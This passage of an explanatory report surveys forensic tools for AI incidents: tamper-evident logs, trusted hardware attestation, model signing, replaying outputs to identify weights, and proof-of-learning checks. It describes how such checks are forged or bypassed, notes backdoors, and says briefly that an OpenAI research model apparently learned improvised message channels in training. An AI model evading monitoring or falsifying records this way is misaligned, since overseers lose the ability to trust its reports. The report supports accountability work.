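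The researchers changed a 10,000-event log at ten different places and checked whether each layer of protection revealed it:

| Type of change | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

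The hash chain did not detect changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. The perfect scores for Merkle trees depend on nobody recalculating the stored tree to match the edit.

Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds per event, and the full system took 47.6. (The abstract gives the added time as about 48 microseconds, but the difference between these medians is about 27.) Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Every hundredth event took around 30 milliseconds because the computer also prepared a blockchain transaction, which a working system could send in the background. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to answer.

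Publication can also be cheap. At assumed prices, publishing after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If an agent produces one event per second, this interval leaves up to 100 seconds of events exposed. Publishing after every ten events reduces that to ten seconds and raises the cost on the low-cost network to about $23.

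A blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a witness or a timestamping service. The researchers acknowledge that if the parties did agree on one, that simpler service may be the better choice, but they didn't test the two side by side.

The recorder's most practical benefit for an investigator may be its labelled fields rather than its cryptography. In one invented case, the researchers searched for the safety check that had assessed a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only the correct one.

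### When an entry counts as saved

Software often reports that it has saved a log entry while the entry is still only in the computer's memory. If the machine then crashes, the entry is lost. This is a serious weakness in an incident log, because the last entries before a crash may explain its cause.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured what it costs to wait. Beshane's prototype checks each AI request against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt states whether the computer had finished forcing the entry into permanent storage. These are the results on one Apple computer with four requests running at a time:

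| What the system does before it answers | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy, without logging | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Also writes and signs an entry, which a crash could still erase | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Also waits for permanent storage | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Sixteen milliseconds would hardly delay an agent, but a busy service would soon hit the limit of 242 requests per second. Running more requests at once didn't raise that limit, because the system saves entries one at a time to keep them in order. The figures may be quite different on other storage hardware.

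The receipts matter more to an investigator than the speed, because a customer who keeps one can later demand the matching entry, so the company can't drop it unnoticed. Beshane's tests covered half-written and corrupted entries, gaps in the numbering, reused request numbers and signatures from the wrong key. They didn't cover an administrator who replaces the software, keys and log together, or a company that restores an older valid copy of the whole log or shows different versions to different people. The paper explicitly excludes these attacks, but they are the ones a company under investigation is best placed to carry out.

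### Logging beneath the agent

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logger for ordinary Linux computers. Nitro records programs' requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It doesn't record what a model wrote, but if an agent's harness left a tool call out of the transcript, Nitro could still show the files and connections the call involved.

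Many systems place new log entries in a queue before securing them, so an intruder who gains administrator access quickly enough can delete evidence of the break-in from the queue. To address this, Nitro computes a code for each entry immediately, in the operating system's kernel, and then changes the key as Schneier and Kelsey proposed. It also encrypts the codes it stores as it goes, so that an intruder can't cut off the end of the log and reuse an older code that matches the shortened version.

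Nitro detected the tampering in all 40 tests, 20 for each of two attacks, and correctly identified the entries that were still intact. In one attack, a program exploited a real Linux flaw to gain administrator rights, and its log was cut short at a random point. The other used recorded data from an attack through the Firefox browser.

Nitro lost at most about 2% of the log data in seven stress tests, while an earlier system, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98%. Nitro's reported overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of existing systems in stress tests, and 2 to 10 times lower in everyday use.

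Even a 2% loss could confuse an investigator, because if an overloaded computer drops an entry after Nitro signs it, the log should fail its check just as if somebody had deleted the entry. A variant called Nitro-R reduces the load by leaving out repeated events, though this can make the log less precise about when events happened.

Like Schneier and Kelsey's method, Nitro protects only against an intruder who takes control after logging has begun.

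### Secure hardware when the suspect owns the machine

The methods described so far protect entries after the logging software has written them. The owner can also change the software to skip certain events, and witnesses will then receive valid roots for an incomplete log.

Secure hardware is meant to prevent this. Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the computer's administrator can't read or alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer, producing an *attestation*. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published logging software.

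Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the program that carries out an agent's tool calls in such an environment, although they haven't built this. This would make it harder for the company to make a tool call without logging it, but the company could still give the agent a way to act that bypasses the protected program.

Other designs use hardware to protect finished entries. Zhao and colleagues describe HardLog and OmniLog, which send entries to a separate device that nobody can overwrite. They also compared Nitro with NoDrop, which uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the log. NoDrop is designed to lose no data, but its overhead was on average more than ten times Nitro's.

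All such hardware is vulnerable to someone who can open the machine. Crosby and Wallach warned in 2009 that secure logging hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which showed that current server processors don't. They connected inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory chips, watched the encrypted data and recovered secret keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid attestation for a program that isn't running in a protected environment. Two other attacks published that year, Battering RAM and WireTap, broke similar protections on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, consider physical attacks like these outside the scope of the protections.

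Attestation is still useful against network intruders and AI agents, because neither can attach equipment to a memory chip. An AI company that runs its own data centre can attach such equipment whenever it likes, so attestation is more convincing if an independent company houses the servers and records who opens them.

Someone with a stolen attestation key also can't change a root that a witness already holds. If the accounting firm's provider had sent a witness the root of its log at 09:00 on 10 June, half an hour after the switch, breaking into its own processors later wouldn't have helped it move the entry to 11 June. It would have had to falsify the entry in that first half hour, two hours before the firm overpaid its supplier.

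## Proving which weights produced an output

Suppose the accounting firm's provider still has two versions of its model from June 2026, the original and the less precise one it switched to at 08:30 on 10 June. An investigator wants to know whether these are really the files the provider was using, and which one misread the invoice that the firm overpaid at 11:00. A signature can show that a file has not changed since a certain date, but to find out which version misread the invoice, someone has to run both on it again.

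### Signing a large model

A published model is a collection of files. Most of the data is weights, often split over several files, and the rest includes settings and a tokenizer, which converts text to tokens. The version of Llama 3.1 shown in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* takes up 131 GB. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older ways of signing software work badly for such collections. Signing each file separately lets someone combine genuine files that don't belong together. Signing everything as a single block means processing the whole block again after even a small change to one settings file.

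A free tool called model-signing avoids both problems by signing a list of the files. Its developers, who work at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released version 1.0 in April 2025 through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). Two months later Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented its file format as a standard. Signing works as follows:

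1. The tool hashes each file and writes the file names and hashes into a list, the *manifest*. It can hash very large files in pieces.
2. The developer signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file.
3. The tool saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file and leaves the model itself unchanged.

The developer can sign with an ordinary secret key or through Sigstore, a public signing service. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a developer signing with Sigstore first proves their identity, for instance by logging in to a company account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a key. The signature and certificate go into a public tamper-evident log. Because the log entry is dated, anyone can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. A company can also watch the log for models that an employee has signed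 in its name without permission.

To verify a preserved model, the investigator gives the tool the files, the signature and the identity that should have signed them. The tool checks the signature, the identity and the log entry, then hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration on an IBM model, deleting one settings file makes verification fail. The investigator has to specify the expected identity because an intruder who replaced the weights could sign the replacement under their own name.

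The date in the public log may be the most useful part of a Sigstore signature file in a dispute. If the provider signed its original weights through Sigstore on 1 June, it can't alter them in July and present the altered weights as the June version. Signing with an ordinary key doesn't prevent this, because the signature file then contains no log entry.

By late 2026 a few large companies had adopted the standard, at least in part. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Customers verify them with NVIDIA's own certificate rather than through Sigstore, so the signatures apparently have no public log entry showing when they were made. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, that signs models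 automatically as users upload them. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the download page for the tool's October 2025 version, still lists it as alpha software.

All of these signatures are on models that people download. Customers of a hosted model never receive the files, so only the provider or an investigator with access to its systems could check the signatures.

### What a valid signature leaves open

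A valid signature doesn't show that anyone deployed the signed files. The accounting firm's provider could sign the original weights but serve the cheaper ones. Sharif, who has submitted a draft standard on this problem to the IETF, writes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a particular model version.

The signature also covers only the files in the manifest. That normally leaves out the system prompt, the serving software and any *adapters* the provider adds later. An adapter is a small set of extra weights loaded alongside a model to change its behaviour. The edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide" was in its system prompt, and Anthropic's three faults of 2025 were in its serving systems, so any signatures on the two companies' weights would have stayed valid throughout.

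A signature also doesn't show that the weights were sound when the developer signed them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. An investigator could then compare the two manifests and ask the developer to explain any difference. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signatures can't reveal an earlier change.

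The coalition also claims that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence". This is surely wrong, because if a signed model turns out to have a backdoor, the signature is good evidence that the backdoor was there when the developer signed it.

### Errors from faulty chips

Weights can also contain errors that nobody put there. In *silent data corruption*, a faulty chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Storage systems usually have codes that detect changed bits, but *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) points out that calculation errors are harder to detect because they leave nothing to inspect. The training software treats the wrong number as correct, and the error passes into the weights. If the developer then hashes and signs those weights, they will pass every later hash and signature check.

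*Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives some indication of how common this is. Google's engineers set up training to immediately rerun any step with suspicious measurements. About 0.25% of steps were rerun, and 6% of those reruns confirmed a hardware fault, so confirmed faults affected roughly one step in 6,700. This count excludes errors that did not look suspicious.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn after they failed tests for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, with the arithmetic set up so that healthy machines always got identical results. The training loss, the usual measure of a model's errors, was nearly identical on every machine, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted from the correct ones. On one machine the drift began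 only after step 450.

The drift often did little harm. When the researchers trained an existing model further on sets of questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on one set. The finished model got every question in that set wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. An investigator who had only the weights might easily suspect sabotage.

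A normal loss curve in a training log is weak evidence that the hardware was sound. When Xia and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training two small models, the errors that did the most lasting damage barely moved the loss at first. These errors were in the calculations that determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token. The experiment corrupted 100,000 numbers in each affected step, which is probably far more than a typical fault would. Repeating the suspect steps on healthy machines would give better evidence, if the developer kept what that requires. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports reproducing 2,100 training steps bit for bit.

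### Why the same weights can give different text

An investigator who has the right weights can *replay* the logged input and check whether it produces the logged output. Often it doesn't, usually because of rounding, even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the token with the highest score.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100 and five copies of 0.4. If it starts with 100, the first sum is 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. The same happens with each 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 2, and the total is 102.

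Suppose this total is the model's score for the token "March", and "May" has a score of 101. The model writes "May" with the first order of addition and "March" with the second. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may differ too. Real models add thousands of numbers at every step. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model writes when two are almost tied.

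In an experiment published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues report in *DiFR* (2025). According to a summary on OpenAI's user forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company found that the variation did not come mainly from chips finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation.

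The main cause was that a server processes each request in a *batch* with other people's requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. The answer to a prompt therefore depends slightly on how busy the server was, which an investigator can't work out from the prompt.

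Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It released code that gave repeatable results with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B (Willison, 2025), and the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, have since built on it. If the hardware and software also stay the same, a replay should match the original exactly. But the provider must already have been using these routines when it produced the disputed output. If it switches them on only for the replay, the replay will be repeatable but may not match the original, which may have come from a different order of addition.

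A single output that fails to replay does not prove tampering, because a faulty chip can also cause the mismatch. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) found that flipping one important bit during a medical model's calculation changed the text of its answers to 85% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly.

### Comparing the model's internal numbers

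Other methods allow for rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save small records while the model runs. Before choosing each token, a model calculates internal numbers called *activations*. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them. Rounding mostly affects the small ones, so the provider saves only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token answer.

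A verifier later feeds the logged input and output through the claimed weights and compares the resulting activations with the saved ones. The output already exists, so the verifier can process all of it at once instead of generating it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this method to check the work that strangers' computers contributed to a model's training, and reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

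The comparison treats each number as two parts: an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. With the 16-bit numbers that most of the tests used, a record passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, the mantissas may also differ by no more than 10 on average, with a median difference of at most 8. Ong and colleagues tested three honest setups and several kinds of substitution:

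| Difference between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip, number of chips or attention software | At most 28 | Always passed |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 | Always failed |
| Hidden instruction to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty | At least 74 | Always failed |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 | Always failed |
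| Different model | At least 125 | Always failed |

The method also detected every case in which the provider used 16-bit numbers and the verifier expected 32-bit ones, and it made no mistakes in any of these tests. The researchers chose the limits after analysing the same results, which partly explains the perfect score, although the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. They acknowledge that the method may not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation, and that slight fine-tuning and small prompt edits are much harder to detect.

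A more serious weakness for an investigator, which Karvonen and colleagues point out, is that a provider could write any text, run it through the model and save the resulting activations. The record shows that the weights processed the text, not that they generated it. A provider that edits a transcript could therefore produce a matching record for the edited version, unless an outsider already holds a hash of the original record.

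### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues' own method tests whether the model would have chosen the logged tokens. It needs no special record, only the *seed*, the starting number from which software generates its random numbers. At temperatures above zero, serving software commonly adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can generate the same random numbers. For each logged token, the verifier calculates:

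*gap* = (highest total of any token) − (total of the logged token)

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the verifier gets these totals:

| Token | Score | Random number | Total | Gap if the log contains this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 4.6 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0 |
| March | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| April | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The verifier would have chosen "May". If the log contains "March", rounding could explain the difference. It could hardly explain "April".

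When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. But a provider with a slightly wrong setup often still matched on more than 95% of tokens, so a few tokens are weak evidence. The verifier therefore averages the gap over many tokens and compares it with the average from trusted runs. The next table shows how well the average gap separated altered runs from honest ones for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

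| Change by the provider | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The honest runs in this test came from two types of chip, and the normal variation between them hid the small change in sampling temperature. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

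The researchers also simulated a fault in the software that picks tokens, which is where one of Anthropic's faults occurred in 2025. In 1% of cases, the software chose at random between the two highest-scoring tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could not detect this fault from the average gap, but they could detect it perfectly with 10,000 tokens when they counted only the very largest gaps.

In November 2025 they tried the method on five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which involves no random numbers and so needs no seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

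### Which version misread the invoice?

A single invoice reading may be only 60 tokens long, too short to show confidently which version produced it. But the accounting firm has its own copies of all the answers it received that day, which the provider can't edit. If the firm used temperature zero, the investigator can replay every answer on both preserved versions. If the answers before 08:30 fit the original weights and the later ones fit the less precise version, the provider's edited log, which dates the switch to 11 June, must be wrong.

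This could date the switch quite closely. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, 300 tokens were enough to tell 4-bit weights from the original weights almost perfectly. If the provider reduced precision by a similar amount, about five invoices on either side of the switch might be enough.

The investigator needs the weights to replay the output, and the provider may refuse to hand them over. If the provider runs the replay itself, it controls the result. In principle, a *zero-knowledge proof* lets the provider prove that weights with a particular hash produced an output, without revealing the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) presents a system for such proofs that is meant to detect swapped models and undisclosed quantisation. But if the auditor checks only some of the model's layers, tampering in the others can go unnoticed.

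Such proofs can take weeks. Ong and colleagues calculate that with an earlier system, zkLLM, a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation by checking only a random sample of requests. In its example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects only 1% of the dishonest answers it examines, but about 3,000 checks still give a 95% chance of catching the provider. Sampling is useful for supervising a provider, but it is unlikely to settle what happened to one invoice.

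### What the provider has to log

Replay works only if the provider recorded the conditions under which the model ran:

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights and of any adapters | Identifies the version to run |
| Full input, including the system prompt, prompt format and retrieved documents | A few hidden words can change the answer |
| Output as tokens, not only as text | Different tokens can spell the same text |
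| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | Reproduces the random choices |
| Numerical precision of the weights and of stored intermediate results | Lower precision changes the scores |
| Version and settings of the serving software | Affects the order of addition and how the software picks tokens |
| Type and number of chips | Variation between chips can hide small changes |

Some serving software uses *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues propose also recording which tokens the large model accepted and which it replaced, because the two cases involve different calculations. They have not tested their method on such systems.

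Apart from the input and output, these records are small. The provider has to write them as it answers and send a hash of them to an outside witness soon afterwards. If it writes them after a complaint, it can name whichever version of the weights gives a replay that favours it.

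## Checking a claimed training history

Replaying an output can identify the weights that produced it, but can't show how a fault got into them. For that, an investigator needs the training history, which usually has to come from the developer. Suppose the contractor that fine-tuned the refund agent omits the file with the 90-day limit from its account and claims it trained only on correct examples. The marketplace still has the weights the contractor delivered. The investigator has to work out whether the training the contractor describes would have produced them.

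The obvious test is to repeat the training and compare the resulting weights. That may be practical for an afternoon's fine-tune, but repeating the training of a large model would cost about as much as the original run. The rounding differences that make outputs hard to replay also affect training, so even a faithful repeat usually gives different weights. Most methods therefore re-run only parts of the training, and many accept a result that is close to the claimed one rather than identical.

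### Proof-of-learning

A model learns in small *steps*. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how to adjust the weights to reduce the model's errors on them, and makes the adjustment. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the developer save four things along the way:

- the weights, at regular intervals
- a list of the examples used at each step
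- a hash of those examples
- the settings, such as the *learning rate*, which controls how large the adjustments are

The developer signs these records and can have them timestamped. A verifier then checks them:

1. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random. Otherwise a thief could start from a stolen model, train it for a few more steps and claim the whole thing. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
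2. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the recorded steps on the recorded examples.
4. The verifier accepts the segment if the result is close enough to the later checkpoint.

"Close enough" has to allow for hardware noise without letting an unrelated model pass. Jia and colleagues therefore set the tolerance between two measured distances:

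largest error in an honest re-run < tolerance < distance between two models trained independently on the same data

The tests compared the error from repeating training with the distance between independent models, using two image classifiers. For the smaller one, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Repeating all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights, settings and data order gave an error of about 96%, so the full re-run ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would have. Setting the software to a repeatable mode reduced this error to about 57% for the smaller classifier and made no real difference for the larger one. The verifier therefore compares short segments of training. One checkpoint per pass through the data was enough, and many developers already save that many.

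Jia and colleagues designed the method so that a model's owner could prove, against a thief, that it had done the training, and so that a company that pays others to train a model could check the work. For both purposes, it is enough that a forgery takes at least as much computation as honest training. That may not be enough for investigating failures, which the method was not designed to do. A developer under investigation has the genuine records to work from, and might be willing to pay for a second training run if that would hide the cause of an accident.

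### How forged proofs passed

Later in 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported forged proofs that passed the check and took less computation than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that these forgeries worked only with certain settings, which the verifier should choose rather than the forger. A verifier could block them by checking shorter segments. But the team, which included most of the method's inventors, then produced forgeries that took much less computation and did not depend on those settings. One of them passed even when the verifier re-ran every segment.

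A false segment of a training history can pass if its error is within the verifier's tolerance, which has to allow for any difference that noise could explain. One such error hardly matters, but a history can have thousands of segments, and small false changes in each can add up to a completely false route to the final weights.

Another forgery exploited the rule that the verifier checks the segments with the largest changes. A forger who knows this rule can predict which segments the verifier will check, and needs to make only those genuine.

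Fang and colleagues found that a tolerance that shrinks with the size of each change stopped all the forgeries known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones. Proving that would require establishing exactly how much noise honest training can produce on given hardware, and showing that knowing a model's final weights doesn't reduce the computation needed to find a valid training path to them. Both are open problems in the theory of optimisation, and Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove that a check of this kind is robust until researchers understand optimisation better.

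Their attempts to find a valid path to stolen weights failed. In one experiment, they started a new model and tried every example in the training set, but none moved its weights closer to the stolen ones. These results are reassuring for the owner of a stolen model, but they are weaker evidence that a developer who has the real path couldn't change one part of it.

### Committing before knowing the tests

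*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers this harder case as part of a design for how governments could enforce rules on AI training. Under this scheme, AI chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory. The developer would have to explain where those weights came from by providing a *training transcript*, which consists of the settings, the training data in order and the checkpoints.

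Shavit defines a *proof-of-training-transcript* as a procedure that nearly always accepts the true training transcript and rejects one with substantially different data or settings. The procedure has to work even if the developer spends more on the forgery than on the original training. Shavit left finding such a procedure as an open problem.

The paper explains how timing can help the verifier. If the developer lodges a hash of its data and settings with an outsider before training starts, it can't work backwards from the final weights to a false history that fits, because nobody knows those weights yet. If the contractor had sent the marketplace a hash of its training files on the morning of 2 March, it could not have dropped one from the list in April. It could still have trained on a file it never listed, so someone also has to compare the list with the weights.

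The developer also has to commit to its training transcript without knowing how the verifier will test it. A forger can prepare for published tests but not for ones the verifier keeps secret or that someone invents years later. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of not disclosing all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) makes the commitment stricter by calculating the order of the data from the data itself. The developer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a random number it chooses, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, so a developer who later removes an example from the claimed data must also claim a completely different order.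 The verifier can then test whether the checkpoints fit that order.

This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can list the data in advance. That is a serious gap for investigations of AI agents. OpenAI's research model, for example, apparently learned to use improvised message channels in this kind of training.

### What recent examples do to a checkpoint

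Re-running segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for cheaper tests that a verifier could apply to every checkpoint. They found that a language model does slightly better on text that it has just trained on than on similar text that it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. They measure the effect as:

*memorisation* = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on the training example)

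Held-out examples are ones that the developer never uses for training. Suppose that at checkpoint 4 the average loss is 3.30 on held-out examples and 3.29 on the examples that the developer says came next. Memorisation, the difference between the two losses, is then only 0.01. At checkpoint 5 the losses are 3.25 and 3.15, so memorisation has jumped to 0.10. This supports the claim that the model trained on those examples between the two checkpoints. If the jump came between checkpoints 8 and 9 instead, the claimed order would be wrong. If memorisation never jumped, the developer probably didn't use the examples at all.

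The verifier can also use the size of the jumps to estimate an upper limit on how much data the developer skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out examples show a jump below some cutoff, while only 1% of the examples in an honest segment do. If the developer skipped half of a segment, that half will behave like held-out data, and 5.5% of the whole segment will fall below the cutoff. Dividing 5.5% by the 10% rate for held-out data gives an upper limit of about 55%. The verifier still has to re-run the segment to confirm that anything is missing.

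Choi and colleagues tested these methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| False claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong order for the data | The jumps did not appear where the claimed order put them |
| Parts of two runs joined together | The weights changed abnormally at the join, and memorisation of data from before it ended abruptly |
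| Invented checkpoints | The usual jumps were missing, even in a test on 1% of the data |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data skipped | The estimate of skipped data separated all three from honest training |
| Undeclared data in one segment (50% more web text or 5% computer code) | Memorisation showed nothing, but the weights changed unusually far and a re-run did not match |

They also found the pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the exact order of their training data. It was clearer in a model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. In general, it was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

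The last row of the table matters most to an investigator, because a developer with something to hide is more likely to leave out a harmful file than to invent a harmless one. A verifier can't measure memorisation of a file it doesn't know exists. The unusual change in the weights can reveal the undeclared data, but only if the developer added a lot of it to a few segments. Adding a little to many segments leaves no such spike, though re-running segments at random should then find at least one of them. Choi and colleagues expect to miss a modest amount added to only a few segments.

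Their method therefore can't rule out a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because an attacker may need only a few examples to insert one. It can also miss small direct edits to the weights, and a developer might disguise larger changes by misreporting settings such as the learning rate. The contractor's file would probably be easier to detect, because a fine-tune is short and one bad file is likely to be a substantial share of its data.

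### The odds of picking a false segment

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and 10 of them are false. The verifier can afford to re-run 50, and picks them at random after the developer has handed over its records. The chance that all 50 are genuine is:

(990/1000) × (989/999) × … × (941/951) ≈ 0.60

The verifier therefore has about a 40% chance of picking at least one false segment. Raising that to 95% would take about 258 re-runs, or more than a quarter of the compute used for training. If only one segment is false, 50 re-runs have a 5% chance of including it.

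These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If half of the false segments pass because they are within the tolerance, the 40% drops to about 22%.

A 40% chance of being caught may be enough to deter a company that expects many inspections and a heavy penalty. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its check on this idea. The verifier assigns the random seeds and re-runs random parts of the training, and the penalties make cheating to save computing costs unprofitable. This suits a marketplace where strangers earn money by training models, but it is less suited to investigating a failure, because a company that wants to hide the cause of a fatal crash has far more at stake than its computing bill. Zhao and colleagues also mention an intern at ByteDance who attacked the training of a language model, and a saboteur like that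 isn't trying to save on computing either.

An investigator usually has some evidence about which segment to check first. If the contractor's weights changed more than usual in one segment, or its data list has an unexplained gap, the investigator can start there.

### Getting rid of the noise

If honest re-runs always gave exactly the same weights, the verifier could reject any mismatch, and forgers would have no tolerance to exploit. Since 2024, several groups have tried to make re-runs exactly reproducible.

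*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the developer calculate with more digits than it needs and then round the results. Two chips that get slightly different results will usually round them to the same number, but they may disagree near a rounding boundary. For example, when rounding to a whole number, 0.4999 becomes 0 and 0.5001 becomes 1. In those cases the developer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. This stops small differences from building up over the run. The developer also stores hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree so the auditor can compare them efficiently. *OVIG* (2026) keeps a tolerance but sets it from measured noise, and compares the adjustments that the training software calculates.

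*Verde* (2025) has at least two parties run the same training on separate computers. If their results differ, a referee looks for the step where they diverged. If the referee halves the disputed stretch each time, it needs ten comparisons to find one step among 1,024. The referee then finds the single operation where the results diverged within that step and checks only that operation, which takes a tiny fraction of the work of the full run.

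This works only if computers that run the computation correctly always get the same result, so *Verde* includes RepOps, a set of routines that ensures this across different kinds of chip. RepOps performs arithmetic operations in a fixed order and standardises details that vary between chips, such as how they treat numbers extremely close to zero.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn used RepOps to train a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They published the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can re-run a step on an ordinary computer, including one with an Apple chip, and should get exactly the same bits.

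Repeating a training run exactly on different hardware requires the same random numbers and data order, as well as identical arithmetic. Different chips generate different random numbers from the same seed, so the team calculates each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The team also makes the order of the data independent of the number of machines, so that an auditor with one computer processes the examples in the same order as the cluster that did the original training.

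If the check allows no tolerance, a one-bit difference shows that something is wrong. The cause might be a false record or a faulty chip that silently corrupted data. Re-running the step on several machines would show whether the auditor's chip was at fault, but not whether the mismatch came from a faulty chip on the developer's side or a deliberately false record.

Re-running all of OPEN-1B's training on one ordinary computer would take too long, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. Donaghy and colleagues write that the run produces a single hash that definitively proves they trained the model as declared. That would be true only once someone had checked every step. Until then, an unchecked step could be false and the hash would still match the false record.

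### Checking a run without publishing it

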